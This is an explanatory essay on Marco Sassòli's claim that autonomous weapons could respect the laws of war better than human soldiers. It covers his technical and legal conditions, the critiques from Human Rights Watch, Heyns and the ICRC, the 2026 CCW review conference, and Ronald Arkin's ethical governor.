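# Marco Sassòli's argument that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war better than humans

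## What Sassòli claims and why

In 2014 Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, argued that autonomous weapon systems might one day respect international humanitarian law better than human soldiers do. International humanitarian law (IHL), or the laws of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. His claim holds only if engineers build machines that can perceive the legally relevant facts and that will not stray from their makers' instructions. It also depends on a contested reading of the law, under which choosing targets requires no subjective value judgements.

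An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In an April 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, said that no one had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, but he listed systems in service that had some degree of it. These included the US Navy's Phalanx, which automatically detects, tracks and engages missiles and aircraft that threaten a ship, and Israel's Harpy, which finds and destroys radar emitters. Sassòli's *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014) considers more ambitious systems that would pick out and engage targets in an open, unstructured and changing environment. He wrote that no existing weapon could do that, though developers might manage it within twenty years.

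The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, reported in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, often with a human supervising. They generally use them where there are no civilians, which tests little of what Sassòli claimed. The ICRC warned that these limits on use are loosening.

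His comparison between machines and soldiers concerns four groups of rules:

- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. A patrol may fire on enemy soldiers unloading a truck, but not on the shopkeeper across the street.
- Proportionality: attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Flattening a full apartment block to kill one lookout would break this rule.
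- Precautions: attackers must do what is feasible to verify targets, reduce civilian harm and stop an attack that proves unlawful. A crew that sees a school bus pull up beside its target has to call off the strike if the expected harm has become excessive.
- Protection of people hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture: attackers must spare them. A sentry who has shot an intruder may not fire again once the intruder lies helpless on the ground.

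Soldiers break all of these rules, sometimes by mistake and sometimes on purpose, and Sassòli had seen the results first-hand. He worked for the ICRC from 1985 to 1997 as deputy head of its Legal Division, head of its delegations in Jordan and Syria, and protection coordinator for the former Yugoslavia, according to the University of Geneva's *Professor Marco Sassòli*. He became a professor at Geneva in 2004. He also spent a sabbatical in 2011 as legal adviser to the ICRC's delegation in Islamabad, according to the Henry Dunant Prize Foundation (2024), which gave him its Field Prize in 2024. Sassòli traced his optimism to this experience. He had met so many violations by human beings in real conflicts, and never one by a robot, that his first feeling was "not skepticism, but hope", though he admitted in the same sentence that there were no such robots in the conflicts he witnessed.

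The article appeared during a campaign to ban autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch had published *Losing Humanity*, a report opposing them, in November 2012, and a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London on 23 April 2013. Heyns asked states for national moratoria the following month. In November 2013, the 117 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, agreed to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts. Sassòli presented his argument twice that spring, first at an ICRC expert meeting in Geneva in March and then before the CCW states.

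Mary Wareham (2014), the campaign's coordinator, recorded in *Report on Activities* that five states called for a ban at the May meeting and that no state vigorously defended the weapons. But two other lawyers on Sassòli's panel, Nils Melzer and Matthew Waxman, also thought that removing human emotion could spare civilians. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch reminded delegates that other legal experts disagreed. More recently, Kate Conroy (2024), speaking on a panel at the Red Cross's international conference, agreed that autonomous weapons could come to comply with IHL better than humans, provided that people invest in the necessary capabilities.

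### The reasons

Sassòli's argument begins with deliberate war crimes. He wrote that only human beings can be inhuman, and that only they can choose to break the rules their superiors have taught them. A soldier may shoot a wounded prisoner even though he knows it is forbidden. A machine programmed not to attack the wounded may mistake a wounded man for one who is still fighting, but it cannot choose to disregard its program and attack him anyway.

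With an autonomous weapon, the human choice moves to whoever designs it, and Sassòli thinks this is an improvement. He considers it more reasonable to expect lawful conduct from a person who builds a weapon "in a peaceful workplace" than from a soldier on a battlefield, and easier to ensure it. A programmer is not under fire and has time to consult a lawyer.

Sassòli also points out that a robot does not hate or fear, does not get hungry or tired, and has no survival instinct. Writers on this subject tend to merge their lists, but the wording differs. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Sassòli cites and whose case he found "powerful, but not always entirely convincing", speaks of anger and revenge. Sassòli's list covers honest mistakes as well as crimes, because hunger and tiredness make people careless.

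Sassòli gives the survival instinct a larger role than the rest. Human beings often kill to avoid being killed. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approach without slowing has a few seconds to decide whether to shoot, and may die if he waits and turns out to be wrong. A robot can delay using force until the last moment, when it has established that the target and the attack are lawful. Heyns had made the same point a year earlier, writing that a robot that could not tell whether a stranger was a combatant could move closer and fire only if fired upon.

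Sassòli also holds that machines can sense more information at once than a human can and process it faster. He adds that as weapons become quicker and more complex, the humans directing them may be unable to keep up with the information and the decisions. Autonomous weapons are themselves one cause of this speed-up, which weakens the argument. An army that fields them to keep pace with an enemy's machines meets a military need, but it may not make civilians any safer.

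Sassòli also quotes the line "Robots do not rape" from Heyns's report to the UN Human Rights Council. The line ends a paragraph on human failings that robots would lack, such as revenge, panic and prejudice. In the sentence just before it, Heyns writes that robots would not intentionally make civilians suffer, for example through torture, "unless specifically programmed to do so". Sassòli omits this proviso, and several of his critics based their replies on it.

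At the ICRC meeting in March he added that developing autonomous weapons might have the further benefit of pushing states to clarify rules that have stayed vague for decades, because programmers need precise instructions. For example, an engineer has to know what "excessive" harm means in each kind of case, while an army can leave that to a commander's judgement.

Sassòli accepted that technical failures would happen, and his benchmark for the weapons was the average soldier. Heyns reported that other supporters of the weapons used the same benchmark, and remarked that it is "not always a very high standard". He also noted the resulting argument that states might have a duty to use a robot if it complied better than the human alternative, much as some human rights groups have argued that armies with "smart" bombs should use them instead of less discriminating ones.

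### What autonomy adds to an empty cockpit

Some of the advantages Sassòli lists belong to any weapon with no human on the spot. A remotely piloted drone has nobody aboard either, but a person still decides when it fires. Sophie Bobillier, a Geneva master's student who prepared a teaching case on autonomous weapons under Sassòli's supervision, asked readers which of the benefits claimed by a US Defense Department task force were "genuinely autonomous" and which came from vehicles under human guidance.

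| Sassòli's reason | Does a remotely piloted drone already provide it? | What autonomy adds |
|---|---|---|
| No survival instinct, so the weapon can hold fire | Yes: the operator sits out of reach | Little, except when the radio link fails |
| No fear | Mostly: the operator may still fear for troops on the ground | Removes the remaining fear |
| No hunger or tiredness | Partly: crews work in shifts but still tire | Takes fatigue out of the decision to fire |
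| More information, processed faster | Partly: the sensors can be the same, and software can sort data for a human | No human delay and no transmission lag |
| A maker in a peaceful workplace | Partly: the drone operator works far from the fighting too | Moves the decision from the hour of attack to the design stage |
| No hate | No | The whole benefit |
| No deliberate disobedience | No | The whole effect, good and bad |

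The point about the survival instinct is probably the most persuasive on the list, but it depends very little on autonomy. A state could already have weapons that can wait before firing and keep a human in charge of the trigger. Autonomy mainly removes hate and disobedience at the moment of attack, and adds speed.

The benefit Sassòli hopes for comes from a machine that takes its time. Heyns, however, thought the quickening pace of warfare was perhaps the foremost reason for states to move from remote control to autonomy, since machines react far faster than people and can keep operating after the enemy has cut their communications. One weapon could do both, but a state that buys it for its speed may not program it to take its time. Speed also weakens human supervision. Heyns observed that a person with the power to override a robot may in practice have no chance to use it, because the robot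 completes its decisions in nanoseconds.

The lack of a survival instinct also does not guarantee restraint. Engineers can program a machine to protect itself, and the owner of an expensive one has a reason to ask for this. At the CCW meeting, Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, asked what an unmanned vehicle should do after losing contact with its base, and whether it may fire to defend itself. Sassòli's robot can hold its fire, but whether it does so depends on the instructions its owners give it.

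However, Heyns cited military experts who hold that taking life generally becomes easier as the distance between attacker and target grows. This objection applies to drones as much as to autonomous weapons, but it means that keeping frightened soldiers away from the scene also keeps them from seeing the victims' faces.

### Compassion

Sassòli lists only the human traits that make soldiers worse, but Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* that other traits make them better. Although the organisation conceded that immunity to fear and rage had some merit, it argued that emotion is also one of the best safeguards against the killing of civilians. It suggested that armies know this, since they train recruits to suppress their horror at killing. Its main example is a child who points a gun at a robot. The robot might shoot, perhaps lawfully, whereas a soldier might think of his own children,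 hold fire and try to capture the child or advance another way.

Human Rights Watch returned to the argument in 2018, adding that most people have an innate resistance to killing, based on their understanding of what a death means, that no machine could share. Heyns similarly argued that soldiers can be depraved but can also show "some measure of grace and compassion", while machines built to always meet the legal minimum could not exceed it.

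Sassòli's claim is about compliance with IHL, and by Human Rights Watch's own account, the soldier who spares the armed child does more than the law may require. An army of machines could therefore comply with the law more often than an army of people and still kill some whom people would have spared. Heyns went further and asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they comply with IHL and save lives on average. Both objections are about whether compliance is the right measure, so neither settles whether machines or humans would comply better.

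Compassion does affect compliance when it stops a soldier from committing a crime, and the two sides rely on different experiences of how people behave. Human Rights Watch quotes a writer who believes that most people would rather die than kill. Sassòli had spent years in places where the inhibition against killing had plainly failed. The violations that gave him hope in machines were real, whereas the example of the child is hypothetical. But an ICRC delegate would find few traces of crimes that soldiers held back from committing. Arkin's evidence on how soldiers behave is also relevant.

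### Unlawful orders

Sassòli's argument about disobedience faces a more serious objection. He counts it as an advantage that a machine cannot choose to break its instructions, and he has in mind soldiers who break lawful ones, but some soldiers disobey because their instructions are criminal. Human Rights Watch called fully autonomous weapons perfect tools of repression because even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, whereas robots would carry out the order however inhumane. Heyns also doubted that robots could tell a legal order from an illegal one.

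Heather Roff (2014), in *ICRAC statement on legal issues to the 2014 UN CCW Expert Meeting*, answered Sassòli's panel the next day on behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers that supports a ban. Roff called it "politically myopic" to justify autonomous weapons by saying that they do not rape, because rape in war has often been an instrument of state policy. Her point applies to any violation ordered by superiors. Wareham noted that the delegate of Belarus raised an extreme case at the same meeting, in which a government might regard the entire adult population of an enemy country as potential soldiers and program its weapons to kill every adult.

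A weapon that cannot disobey will not violate lawful orders that protect civilians, but it also will not refuse unlawful orders to harm them. Its effect on civilians therefore depends on who is responsible for an army's violations. Sassòli's argument is strongest for an army that already takes the law seriously. If the high command wants to respect IHL and its troops break the rules out of hatred or panic, obedient machines should help. If the high command wants the violations, the machines will make things worse, because a massacre no longer needs hundreds of willing people, any of whom might refuse or talk.

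### Responsibility for the program

Sassòli's answer to the problem of ordered crimes is that IHL binds only human beings, so the people who plan an attack remain answerable for it. They may be far away and may have done their work long before, as long as they set the parameters for the attack, make sure the robot keeps to them and give it the information it needs to apply them. A government that programs its weapons to kill all adults, for example, has itself broken the law.

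Most of IHL applies during armed conflict, but engineers may finish a weapon's software years before any war begins. At the ICRC meeting, Sassòli proposed that IHL should govern everything a state does with the aim of producing effects in an armed conflict. For those who reject this, he argued that a state that goes to war with a weapon programmed to violate IHL has, from the first day, failed to take all feasible precautions. On either view, the state is responsible. He acknowledged that the criminal responsibility of individuals was "trickier", and in the abstract of his article he listed the accountability of those who produce and program the systems among the matters that "must be clarified".

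Sassòli's argument relies heavily on the designer, but war crimes exist only in connection with an armed conflict, and a peacetime programmer acts before there is one. This is a large gap in the argument. Even if prosecutors overcame that obstacle, they would have to find a culprit, which is easy only when someone has deliberately sabotaged the rules. For other cases, Heyns pointed out that a vast number of people contribute to such a weapon and that probably none of them will understand how all its components interact. Commanders are responsible for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about, but he doubted that they would understand the software well enough to be held criminally liable. Roff objected that a commander cannot have effective control over a system that learns and behaves probabilistically. Thilo Marauhn, a German law professor who addressed the CCW the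 same day, disagreed with this line of criticism. He argued that the decisive moment is the launch of the attack, and that neither the programmer nor the commander would escape the law.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) treats state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as complementary ways to prevent such an accountability gap. Sassòli's answer is much firmer on state responsibility. Yet individual criminal responsibility is what would give an engineer a personal reason to refuse an unlawful specification, as the fear of a court martial gives a soldier a reason to obey the law.

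His words "and to ensure" raise the further problem of who does the ensuring. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Heyns described this as "internal introspection, not external inspection", and nobody can compel a state to disclose the outcome. He saw more promise in the machines, which can leave a digital trail of everything they do. He suggested making recording devices compulsory, along with a review of the footage after every lethal use. The recordings would be better evidence than most battlefields yield, but they would start out in the hands of the government that deployed the weapon. If the crime was ordered, the same government would also have hired the programmers and conducted the review.

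## The conditions Sassòli attaches

Sassòli's claim that machines would comply better than soldiers depends on two technical assumptions and his reading of international humanitarian law (IHL). In his summary for the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the record of its March expert meeting, he states these conditions before presenting the weapons' advantages, which he introduces with the words "If my two technical assumptions and my understanding of IHL are correct".

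### The two technical assumptions

Sassòli's first assumption is that people can keep artificial intelligence under control. He supposes that even a weapon that learns cannot act against its creators' wishes, or at least that they can limit its autonomy in that respect. His reason is that IHL binds only human beings, and they cannot remain responsible for a weapon's conduct unless they can always predict it.

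This is a demanding standard. Heyns pointed out at the same meeting that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable even though computers do not act at random, because nobody can foresee every interaction between a weapon and a complex environment. For example, a program that fires at any vehicle with a certain heat signature always follows its rule, but its owner may not know that a farmer will drive a tractor with a similar signature through the area that afternoon.

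The second assumption is that engineers could one day build a machine that makes distinctions as well as the average soldier. The machine would have to perceive the information that IHL makes relevant and then apply IHL to it, and Sassòli thought perception was the main challenge. He said only that he "cannot exclude" that such a machine could be built. The experts at the meeting disagreed about whether technology would reach that level.

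The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together because, in 2014, the methods most likely to make a machine good at distinctions also made it hard to predict. Darren Ansell, who spoke at the meeting about decision-making software, said that many of the better-performing techniques for classifying objects and making plans are often unpredictable, and that some even use random processes. All the safety-critical software in aircraft at the time always gave the same output for the same input, and regulators had no way to certify any other kind.

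The ICRC has since treated predictability as a legal requirement. It set out this view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* in October 2025, and reissued the paper with a summary in March 2026. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature, and therefore already prohibited by existing law, if it is so opaque that its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output. It thinks the same is probably true of machine-learning weapons whose functioning can change after launch. Sassòli, who used to work for the ICRC, also considers unpredictable weapons unacceptable.

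### Whether targeting needs value judgements

Sassòli's legal premise is that the rules on targeting depend on "an objective assessment of facts" and do not require subjective value judgements, which he agrees a machine cannot make. A judgement is subjective in this sense if two commanders with identical information could reach opposite conclusions and both be correct. If the law required such judgements, better sensors and software would not help a machine comply with it.

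Several authors and military manuals call these decisions subjective. Sassòli replied that this may only describe the "unfortunate reality" of how commanders decide, and that the decision should ideally be as objective as possible. For proportionality, he wanted states to agree on a formula and on indicators of what should and should not count, and he wanted human operators to use the formula too. He conceded that someone must still assess each case separately, and that manufacturers might be unable to produce indicators for an infinite variety of situations. But he thought this showed that the assessment is difficult, not subjective.

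Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School who spoke at the same meeting, interpreted the law differently. The First Additional Protocol requires commanders to take precautions to protect civilians, and Asaro argued that this implies a duty to reason morally about each attack. Such reasoning means weighing values that have no common measure and choosing an action one can take responsibility for. He thought algorithms could not do this.

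The ICRC holds that the legal definitions of "combatant" and "military objective" call for "context-specific and values-based assessments" that nobody can reduce entirely to a formula. It accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but says that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful. In one of its examples, soldiers may attack a civilian while he is stealing weapons from a military base if he means to give them to the enemy, because he is then taking a direct part in hostilities, but not if he means to sell them for his own profit. Another example is the white flag, which Belgium and France understand as a sign of surrender, and Canada and the United States as a request to talk.

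These examples show that the law depends on context, but not that it depends on values. The thief's purpose is a fact, although a camera cannot detect it, and the meaning of a white flag is set by convention. Sassòli could accept both examples and reply that they bear on his second assumption, about what machines can perceive and work out.

Proportionality is a harder case for him. Suppose everyone agrees that an attack will kill four villagers and put a radar station out of action for a week. Someone still has to decide whether four deaths are excessive, and no further fact about the village or the radar will settle that. A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly focused on this point. Its rapporteur, the Swiss politician Damien Cottier, accepted that well-designed weapons could comply with the rule of distinction. But in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems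 (LAWS) and their necessary apprehension*, Cottier (2023) maintained that people judge proportionality by values, not by numbers or technical indicators. Under the draft resolution, weighing likely civilian casualties against military advantage is a moral as well as a legal judgement, and humans must endorse it. The committee adopted the draft unanimously (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 2022, provisional text).

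Writing a formula would still require a moral judgement. States would have to decide years in advance how many villagers' deaths would be justified by putting a radar out of action for a week, instead of leaving that decision to the commander on the day. Sassòli could reply that this is an improvement, because states can debate the number in public and apply it equally to everyone. However, Cottier would not accept a formula as a substitute for a person. The explanatory memorandum allows an algorithm to advise on proportionality as long as a human decides whether the system attacks.

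The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether humans can make the value judgement once for a whole class of attacks or must make it again each time. On proportionality, Sassòli's critics have the better case for now. He may well be right that the standard is objective, but a machine would also need a formula to apply it. Courts use an objective standard to decide whether a driver was careless, yet nobody has a formula for carelessness. States have not even settled what should go into a formula for proportionality. The ICRC reports a long-standing controversy over how to count military advantage, in which countries including Australia, France, Germany and the United States measure it against an attack "as a whole" rather than its separate parts.

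### The military-advantage problem

Another difficulty remains even if Sassòli is right about objectivity. He could imagine a robot that senses what it needs to estimate the risk to civilians, but the military advantage of an attack constantly changes with the commander's plans and both sides' operations. Even a perfectly programmed machine could therefore not be "left alone" to apply the proportionality rule, and someone would have to keep updating it. He called this the most serious IHL argument against even the theoretical possibility of weapons that stay fully autonomous for considerable periods.

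Suppose an enemy armoured column is due to cross a bridge at noon. At eight in the morning, a commander launches an autonomous weapon with instructions to find the bridge and destroy it at eleven. The commander expects the explosion to kill about five people in the houses next to it, and judges that these deaths are not excessive in relation to the advantage of delaying the column by two days. At nine, the enemy reroutes the column to a crossing forty kilometres away. The weapon's cameras still show the same bridge, houses and people, so the expected civilian harm has not changed. But destroying the bridge would no longer delay the column, so the attack that was proportionate at eight is plainly excessive by eleven.

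The bridge may also have stopped being a lawful target. The ICRC lists a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross among objects that are military objectives only in particular circumstances. Once the column has turned away, an attack on the bridge could break the rule of distinction even if the houses were empty. Sassòli recognised this, since he wanted the updates to help the system determine what is a military objective.

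The change can also come from the commander's own side. If at ten the commander decides to counter-attack across the bridge, destroying it would hurt their own troops. No sensor could detect this, because nothing at the bridge has changed, so somebody has to send the weapon the new information.

The need for updates makes autonomy less useful to armies. One reason they want such weapons, according to the ICRC's summary of the 2014 meeting, is to depend less on communications links, but nobody can update a weapon that is out of contact. Sassòli makes an exception for attacks expected to have no effect on civilians, or a clearly negligible one, because there is then nothing to weigh against the military advantage. A weapon that hunts submarines in the open ocean could therefore go without updates for much longer than one that circles over a town, although someone would still have to recall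 it if the war ended.

Human soldiers have a version of the same problem, since a bomber crew under radio silence will not hear that the column has changed its route either. The problem is less severe for the crew, which is usually out of contact for hours, while a machine could be out of contact for weeks. The crew may also notice that the road is empty and wonder why. Some missions are less exposed to the problem than the attack on the bridge. The ICRC gives the example of weapons that circle in search of enemy radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. The attacker may assess the value of destroying each radar in light of the whole attack, so that value should change little while the attack continues.

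### Comparing each attack with the average soldier

Sassòli's benchmark is the average soldier, and he requires the comparison "for every attack". Within a single attack, he allows the machine's strengths to offset its weaknesses. It might predict the spread of an explosion better than a soldier and recognise a civilian vehicle less well, and still do better overall. But good results in one attack cannot make up for bad results in another. Even if a weapon outperformed soldiers in a thousand desert engagements, it could not be used in a crowded market where soldiers would do better. This makes his test much stricter than the one implied by the common argument that autonomous weapons would save lives on average.

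Sassòli adds that people must first set parameters for comparing the weapon with average soldiers, which requires knowing how well those soldiers perform in a given kind of attack. The weapon would then have to make the comparison in the circumstances of each attack and indicate when it cannot carry out the attack and a human must. It would therefore need to detect the limits of its own competence, as well as distinguish fighters from civilians. A human would also have to be within reach, with enough time to take over.

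Heyns, who had already questioned this benchmark, argued at the meeting that machines would have to perform at least slightly better than humans, because the law requires attackers to minimise civilian casualties. He expected that in practice people would hold machines to a significantly higher standard, as they do medical specialists.

An attacker has to take only feasible precautions, and Sassòli argues that feasibility depends on what the humans using the machine could do, not on what the machine itself could do. The owner of a very fast weapon therefore couldn't excuse a failure to warn civilians simply by pleading that the machine had no time. The ICRC takes the same position in its recent paper, where it argues that an attacker who could have given a warning by using a different weapon may have to use that weapon instead.

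Sassòli and the ICRC differ more over the duty to interrupt an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Sassòli called this duty "particularly tricky" and concluded that engineers must make the system as good as a human at perceiving changes around it. The ICRC relies more on a human supervisor, and wants designs that let that person monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time. Where this is impossible, it requires a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, along with a backup self-deactivation feature.

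Because so much was uncertain, Sassòli thought in 2014 that it might be wise to use autonomous weapons only where nobody needs to assess proportionality and the enemy consists of declared hostile forces in a high-intensity conflict. An example is two regular armies fighting in an empty desert. Even there, the weapons must first be able to sense who is surrendering or otherwise hors de combat. He guessed that it would be some time before anyone could use them against insurgents, who are much harder to tell from civilians.

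The ICRC now asks for treaty rules that overlap with these limits. It would restrict the use of autonomous weapons to places without civilians, and their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. It would also ban weapons that target people, which Sassòli did not propose. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. In its view, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising his hands may look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise the rifle to his shoulder. It adds that an army using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender might break the separate rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

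### His account of human control in 2024

Sassòli returned to the subject in April 2024 in *New Challenges and Old Problems for International Humanitarian Law*, a Lieber Institute post about the second edition of his textbook. The new edition adds a discussion of meaningful human control, the disputed standard for how far humans must understand, limit and be able to direct an autonomous weapon. Most states and experts agreed that armies may use lethal autonomous weapons only under such control, although they worded it differently. Sassòli feared that this was a "façade consensus". A person who merely confirms or stops what a computer suggests may serve as an alibi, since the computer processes data thousands of times faster and people tend to trust its output without looking for contrary evidence.

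He therefore tried to say what control consists of, drawing on the work of the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik:

- Awareness: users must know what the system can do and what risks come with software whose outputs nobody can fully explain, though they need not understand how it works inside. A human must also know the environment in which it will operate, and must examine its behaviour and failures afterwards.
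- Choice of weapon, which he calls "weaponeering": a human decides whether to use an autonomous weapon for the mission at all.
- Control of context: a human actively chooses the system's settings and restricts where and for how long it operates.

More of one can compensate for less of another. In the bridge example, a commander who knows little about the enemy's plans could shorten the mission from three hours to ten minutes, so that the column has less time to change its route.

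Sassòli thought the most controversial question was whether humans must also be able to intervene during the operation. If they must, the weapon needs a permanent communication link, has to be able to explain what it is doing, and must switch off its lethal functions when the link fails. He did not commit himself to this requirement, and wrote that humans might instead secure compliance through design, provided they exercise stronger control in the other respects. He also warned that a purely passive veto makes the person who holds it less attentive.

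Sassòli's 2024 account mostly adds detail to his 2014 claim. In 2014 he already accepted that planners could control an attack from far away through its parameters, and he simply assumed that people could predict what the weapon would do. The 2024 account explains how planners might exercise that control. It also supports the assumption by describing how they can make the weapon more predictable if they limit what it is free to do.

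Sassòli's emphasis has also changed somewhat. In 2014 he dismissed the distinction between humans "in", "on" or "out of the loop" as "not very helpful". Ten years later he attributed that opinion to "some" and added that it was no reason to give up on defining human control. The post neither repeats nor withdraws his hope that robots might behave better than soldiers. It also leaves the military-advantage problem unresolved. By his earlier reasoning, a weapon that nobody can contact after launch is acceptable only if its mission is very short or there are practically no civilians nearby.

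Sassòli doubted that states would "soon accept a meaningful operational definition" of human control.

### The review conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW had a chance to prove him wrong at their Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties could block an agreement.

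*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), delegates at about two in the morning were considering a text that would have had them "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold, who works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes the result as an instrument with no clear content and no settled legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called it a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

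Earlier in the week, delegates had also argued about what an instrument would be for. One heavily qualified draft suggested that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". This is close to what Sassòli asked for in 2014, when he wrote that states needed to agree on how to interpret the law they already had. States have now given themselves two more years to discuss it, and any party will be able to veto the result.

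## Arkin's ethical governor and how his case differs

Sassòli left engineers to work out how a machine could apply the law. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had already tried. In a three-year project for the US Army Research Office that ended in 2009, his laboratory designed an "ethical governor", a software component that blocks a robot's lethal action unless the action satisfies rules from the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire). *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" for the robot.

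### His six reasons

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argued that robots could eventually behave more ethically on the battlefield than soldiers do, though never perfectly. He gave six reasons:

- A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold back when it is unsure of a target, and its commander can sacrifice it.
- Engineers will develop sensors that suit the battlefield better than human senses do, such as radar that penetrates walls.
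- Designers can leave out the emotions that cloud judgement, including anger, frustration and fear.
- A robot need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", a human habit of ignoring evidence that contradicts what one already believes.
- It can combine information from many sensors and intelligence sources before it fires, far faster than a person could.
- In a mixed team, it could watch how everyone behaves and report violations, and its presence alone might deter them.

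Several of these advantages also appear in Sassòli's 2014 list. Sassòli drew on Arkin, whom he cites for the sentence about what a robot cannot feel. Only Arkin's list includes scenario fulfilment and the monitoring of comrades.

His example of scenario fulfilment is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's combat system showed it climbing. The case suits Arkin's argument because the crew misread correct data. But software can also give too much weight to an early mistake, and Arkin says only that robots "need not" be vulnerable to this.

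The monitoring of comrades does not require an autonomous weapon. An unarmed robot with a camera could do it.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has since made a similar argument about human bias and negative emotions. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, disputes the prediction that autonomous weapons will target more accurately than humans and calls the comparison flawed.

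### The evidence about soldiers

Arkin relies above all on a survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the team worked there from 28 August to 3 October 2006 at the commanding general's request. Harben reported in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007) that the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and also held focus groups. The survey was the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics.

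About 10 per cent of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant damaging Iraqi property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Well over a third thought torture should be allowed, either to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Arkin also quotes separate figures for the two services:

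| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for unnecessary damage to private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

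Most of these disturbing figures describe attitudes rather than conduct. A Marine who rejects the statement "All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect", as worded in the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, may still never harm one. Some of those who "did not agree" that they would report a killing may have been unsure. Troops also have reasons to hide their own offences, even in a survey, so the true share who committed them could be higher than 10 per cent. The results do not describe the whole army, because the survey covered only troops in Iraq, many of whom had seen heavy losses. The Sun Journal reported that 62 per cent of the soldiers and 66 per cent of the Marines knew someone who had died or suffered a serious injury, or had a casualty in their own team.

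The survey partly supports Arkin's point about anger. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. But so were soldiers who had seen heavy combat or had signs of a mental-health problem, and the survey cannot show how much of the difference anger caused. Soldiers with low levels of anger also mistreated noncombatants.

A larger problem is that kicking a detainee or smashing a family's furniture is not a targeting decision. An autonomous weapon would replace the soldier who decides whether to fire, and the figures Arkin quotes do not show how often soldiers fire at the wrong person. They therefore cannot be used to measure how well an average soldier performs in a given kind of attack, which is the benchmark for Sassòli's test.

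The Army and Arkin also drew different lessons from the results. Over a quarter of soldiers and a third of Marines did not agree that their superiors had clearly told them not to mistreat noncombatants. The survey team recommended better ethics training, which the Army and the Marine Corps began to develop. Arkin concluded that it seems unrealistic to expect normal human beings to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, "even when trained".

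He supports this with older research, including a study of Vietnam veterans. All the men who had been in heavy combat had witnessed atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants, compared with a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent of those in light combat. The study counted witnesses and culprits together, so it does not show how many men committed crimes.

Some of Arkin's evidence helps his opponents. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War. Only 15 per cent of them had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though 80 per cent had had the opportunity. Arkin uses these figures to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters. Historians dispute them, but if they are roughly right, they also fit Human Rights Watch's claim that most people have an innate resistance to killing.

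### How the governor works

The governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Arkin named it after the device that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed.

Arkin's ethical governor checks each lethal action that the robot proposes. It lets permissible actions through and replaces impermissible ones with a "null response", which means the robot does not fire.

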